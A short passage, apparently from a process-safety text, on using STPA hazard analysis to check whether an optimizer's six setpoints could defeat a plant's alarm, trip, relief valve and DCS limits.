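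As with output limits, the safeguards work only if the optimizer cannot weaken them, and only an analysis can establish that. Only an STPA scenario showed that the DCS line allows zero water after a trip. Rebstock adds that hazard analysis may be the only way to get adequate assurance for digital systems of more than trivial complexity. If so, there may be no other way to find the hazards it misses.

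The team can therefore concentrate on how the setpoints affect the safeguards. Six setpoints and four safeguards (the alarm, the trip, the relief valve and the DCS limits) make only 24 pairs, which the team can examine in a half-day session at ten minutes each. For each pair, the team asks whether any value of the setpoint could stop the safeguard from working. This would find the trip's dependence on cooling water, but it would miss the light gas, because the relief valve would open as designed.
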